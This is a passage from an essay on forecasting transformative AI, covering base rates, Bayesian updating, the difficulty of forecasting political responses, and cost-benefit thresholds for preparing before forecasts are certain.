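Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays in 2021 that answered a common objection to forecasts of near-term transformative AI, that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He pointed out that reasonable base rates, such as Davidson's, do not start close to zero, and he argued that the present is already extraordinary. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would grow to more than 10^70 times its present size, a factor larger than the likely number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore be brief by historical standards, and assuming that it will continue indefinitely is not a neutral starting point.

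The growth argument is sound, but it is little use for predicting dates. Growth could end by slowing down, possibly thousands of years from now. If the change were equally likely to come in each of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in this one would be only 1.2%.

A forecaster who starts from Davidson's base rate, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, needs less evidence to conclude that AGI is likely by then than one who starts from 1.2%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't should move the first forecaster to 47%, but the second only to 11%.

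theahura adds that years of progress should have shifted the burden to those who say that AI cannot do a given task. For tests with checkable answers this seems right, and someone who expects AI scores to stop rising next year now needs a specific reason. It is less convincing for unsupervised work in a hospital or for a sudden jump in GDP growth, where AI has no comparable run of successes. Each claim starts from its own base rate, so a forecaster can accept the first one on modest evidence and still ask for much more before believing the others.

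### Politics and other changes without a trend line

Political decisions could slow AI or speed it up, and they rarely follow a smooth curve. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI well did so mainly by taking technical trends seriously, and that this skill will not carry over to politics, economics and culture.

Nardo's main evidence is a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and that AI revenue would be high enough to pay for training runs of over $100 million. But he also expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. The surge was smaller than he feared, and the division didn't happen. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that China would bring its AI companies together by mid-2026,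 but several still compete independently.

One forecaster's record is a small sample, and a striking political prediction may simply have had a lower base rate than a technical one. But Albright's comparison of fields and Tetlock's results on long-range political questions point to the same conclusion.

Some economic questions call for different forecasting methods than political ones. AI revenue has followed a steep trend, but AI's effect on GDP has not shown one yet. A forecaster should check whether the quantity being forecast has a trend before choosing a method.

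Nardo notes that the AI Futures Project leaves political responses out of its calculations. Its dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecast of what will actually happen has to include that possibility. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 48%. The 20% has to be based on how often governments have restricted a profitable technology and on what politicians are doing now, not on a graph of time horizons.

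### Acting before the forecast is certain

People often have to prepare before they know which forecast is right. Suppose preparation costs C, being caught unprepared would cost L, and preparation would prevent a share s of that loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability p satisfies

p > C / (s × L).

For example, a government might spend $1 billion on a system that can quickly support laid-off workers. If sudden job losses would do $20 billion of damage without the system, and it would prevent half of that, the system is worth building if the chance of those losses is above 10%. An official who puts that chance at 15% should build it, even though she expects not to need it.

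A false alarm can also be the worse mistake. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have run short of them. If a shortage is three times as bad as training radiologists nobody will need, hospitals should stop training them only when the chance that AI will replace them is above 75%.

Whether to pause AI development is a harder question. Lifland and colleagues call it urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make one safe. That conclusion depends on more than the date. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of such a system in 2027 might still favour a pause if they think the possible loss is enormous. Someone who puts the chance at 60% might oppose a pause because they expect other countries to ignore it.

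If a measure takes three years to set up, officials must start well before the evidence is conclusive. They can delay an expensive measure until a specified event occurs, such as expert reviewers accepting research papers by AI agents. Among the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee.

None of this justifies raising the probability. The threshold for acting already accounts for the harm of being late, so a forecaster who also raises her probability because the stakes are high counts that harm twice. She also misleads people who face other decisions. A 30% chance that AI will soon replace radiologists justifies planning how to retrain them, but not ending the training of new ones. If she reports 80% to get the planning started, a hospital that trusts her will close its training programme.
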